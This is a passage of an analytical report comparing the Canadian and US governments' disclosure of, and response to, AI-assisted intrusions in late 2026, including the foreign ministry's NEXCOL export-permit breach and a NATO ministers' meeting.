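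The Cyber Centre told organisations to practise for incidents that unfold "within hours rather than days", and warned that they may soon have to make some decisions in minutes. It also told operators of critical infrastructure to plan for the loss of important systems or suppliers, because prevention will sometimes fail. The CIREN initiative is meant to help them keep essential services going.

The foreign ministry discovered the NEXCOL breach a month after this bulletin. The government hasn't explained how or when the intruders got in, so it is unclear whether the ministry had ignored the advice.

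The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security contacts organisations when it learns that someone is targeting them, which may be in time to prevent a breach. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat promised on 30 November that departments would tell people and organisations "as quickly as possible" if a breach had affected their information.

Caruso-Moro and Niari reported that the foreign ministry kept that promise fairly quickly, contacting everyone affected within six days of discovering the breach. An exporter that knows a file was taken can warn its foreign customer and treat any email about that permit with suspicion. The notice can't recover the file, and a small company may not know how a foreign intelligence service could use it.

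### Carney's call for cooperation and the NATO meeting

Prime Minister Mark Carney called AI a growing threat to national security and asked for international cooperation, according to an Associated Press story on ABC 10 News. The case for cooperation is strong because no single government sees the whole operation when attackers rent servers in one country and use a model from another to enter a system in a third.

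His foreign minister, Anita Anand, had an early chance to take this up at a meeting of NATO foreign ministers, where her department said she would discuss "collective responses to cyber and hybrid threats". Hybrid threats are hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and disinformation. Prokerala dates the department's statement to Wednesday, 2 December, the day of the meeting. But The Canadian Press' *Export data breach affected 4,600 people, organizations and 125,000 documents* (2026) included the statement's figures on 1 December, so Anand had probably announced the plan before the ministers met.

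The official accounts give no sign that the attacks were high on the agenda. Anand met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, in Brussels on 1 December. Global Affairs Canada's *Minister Anand meets with NATO Secretary General* (2026) lists Canada's new national security strategy, Arctic security, Ukraine, Russia and defence spending among the topics they discussed. It does not mention the breach her department had disclosed the day before. Such summaries are often incomplete, so she may still have raised it.

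In his preview of the ministers' meeting, Rutte focused on Russia's "campaign of hostile actions" and on support for Ukraine (NATO, 2026). Hostile actions can include cyberattacks, but nobody has publicly blamed Russia for the Canadian breach. NATO (2026) later summarised the meeting as a discussion of Euro-Atlantic security, deterrence and defence, and Ukraine, without mentioning any new steps against AI-assisted intrusions.

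It would not be surprising if the meeting produced no visible results, since it took place two days after Canada's first disclosure and Canada had not named a suspect. Allies can condemn or sanction a government together, but they can do little to an "unknown party". NATO is also taking other steps, including the tenfold rise in cyberdefence spending that DiMolfetta and Konkel reported.

Practical cooperation doesn't depend on foreign ministers. The Cyber Centre helped write CISA's alert, and specialists in the two countries can share the signs of a new tool within hours. This cooperation is less than Carney seems to have in mind, but it is probably more useful to a company under attack than a joint declaration.

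### The two governments compared

| | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of disclosure | Varied; journalists revealed the FBI and spy agency breaches, while the Treasury announced its own | Five days after discovery for NEXCOL; several weeks for the wider activity |
| Detail | No public figures for the FBI or spy agency breaches | System, date of discovery, and numbers of documents and people affected |
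| Willingness to say AI was used | CISA confirmed it for unnamed victims; no agency did so for its own system | The government said its networks appeared to have been attacked with AI tools |
| Help to victims | Response teams, published advice and the Countershift campaign | Direct notices, published advice and help for critical infrastructure |

Canada did better on disclosure, though the comparison is not entirely fair. Thousands of exporters use NEXCOL and would have noticed when the ministry took it offline, so the ministry could hardly have stayed silent. Only the CIA's analysts are likely to notice a problem with one of their systems, and spy agencies have stronger reasons for secrecy. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes network, is a closer comparison because banks depend on it. FinCEN announced the breach itself and told banks which databases appeared to be safe.

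The FBI's silence is harder to defend, because the police forces that rely on its database need to know whether they can trust the records. The bureau may have told them privately. It was also asking other victims to come forward quickly while making no public announcement itself, although a confidential report to the FBI is a smaller step than a public announcement.

The Canadian government responded more slowly than the NEXCOL dates suggest. It had been detecting unauthorised activity in its networks for several weeks before it told the public on 30 November. A government needs some of that time to check what it has found, and an early announcement can tip off the intruders. But with earlier notice, other Canadian organisations might have used those weeks to look for the same signs in their own systems.

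In discussing AI, CISA named five tools but no victims. Its account is more useful to security staff, who can search their logs for traces of those tools. The Canadian government named a victim, which is more useful to people whose data may have been stolen, but it did not name a tool and hedged its statement about AI with "appears".

Canada's direct notices were the quickest help either government is known to have given people affected by these AI-linked breaches. But Canada had only 4,600 people to notify, and most of them had presumably supplied contact details with their applications. The United States has put more people into helping organisations that are under attack or may soon be. Whether that works will depend on how many victims call the FBI before 1 March and how quickly the bureau passes on what they report.
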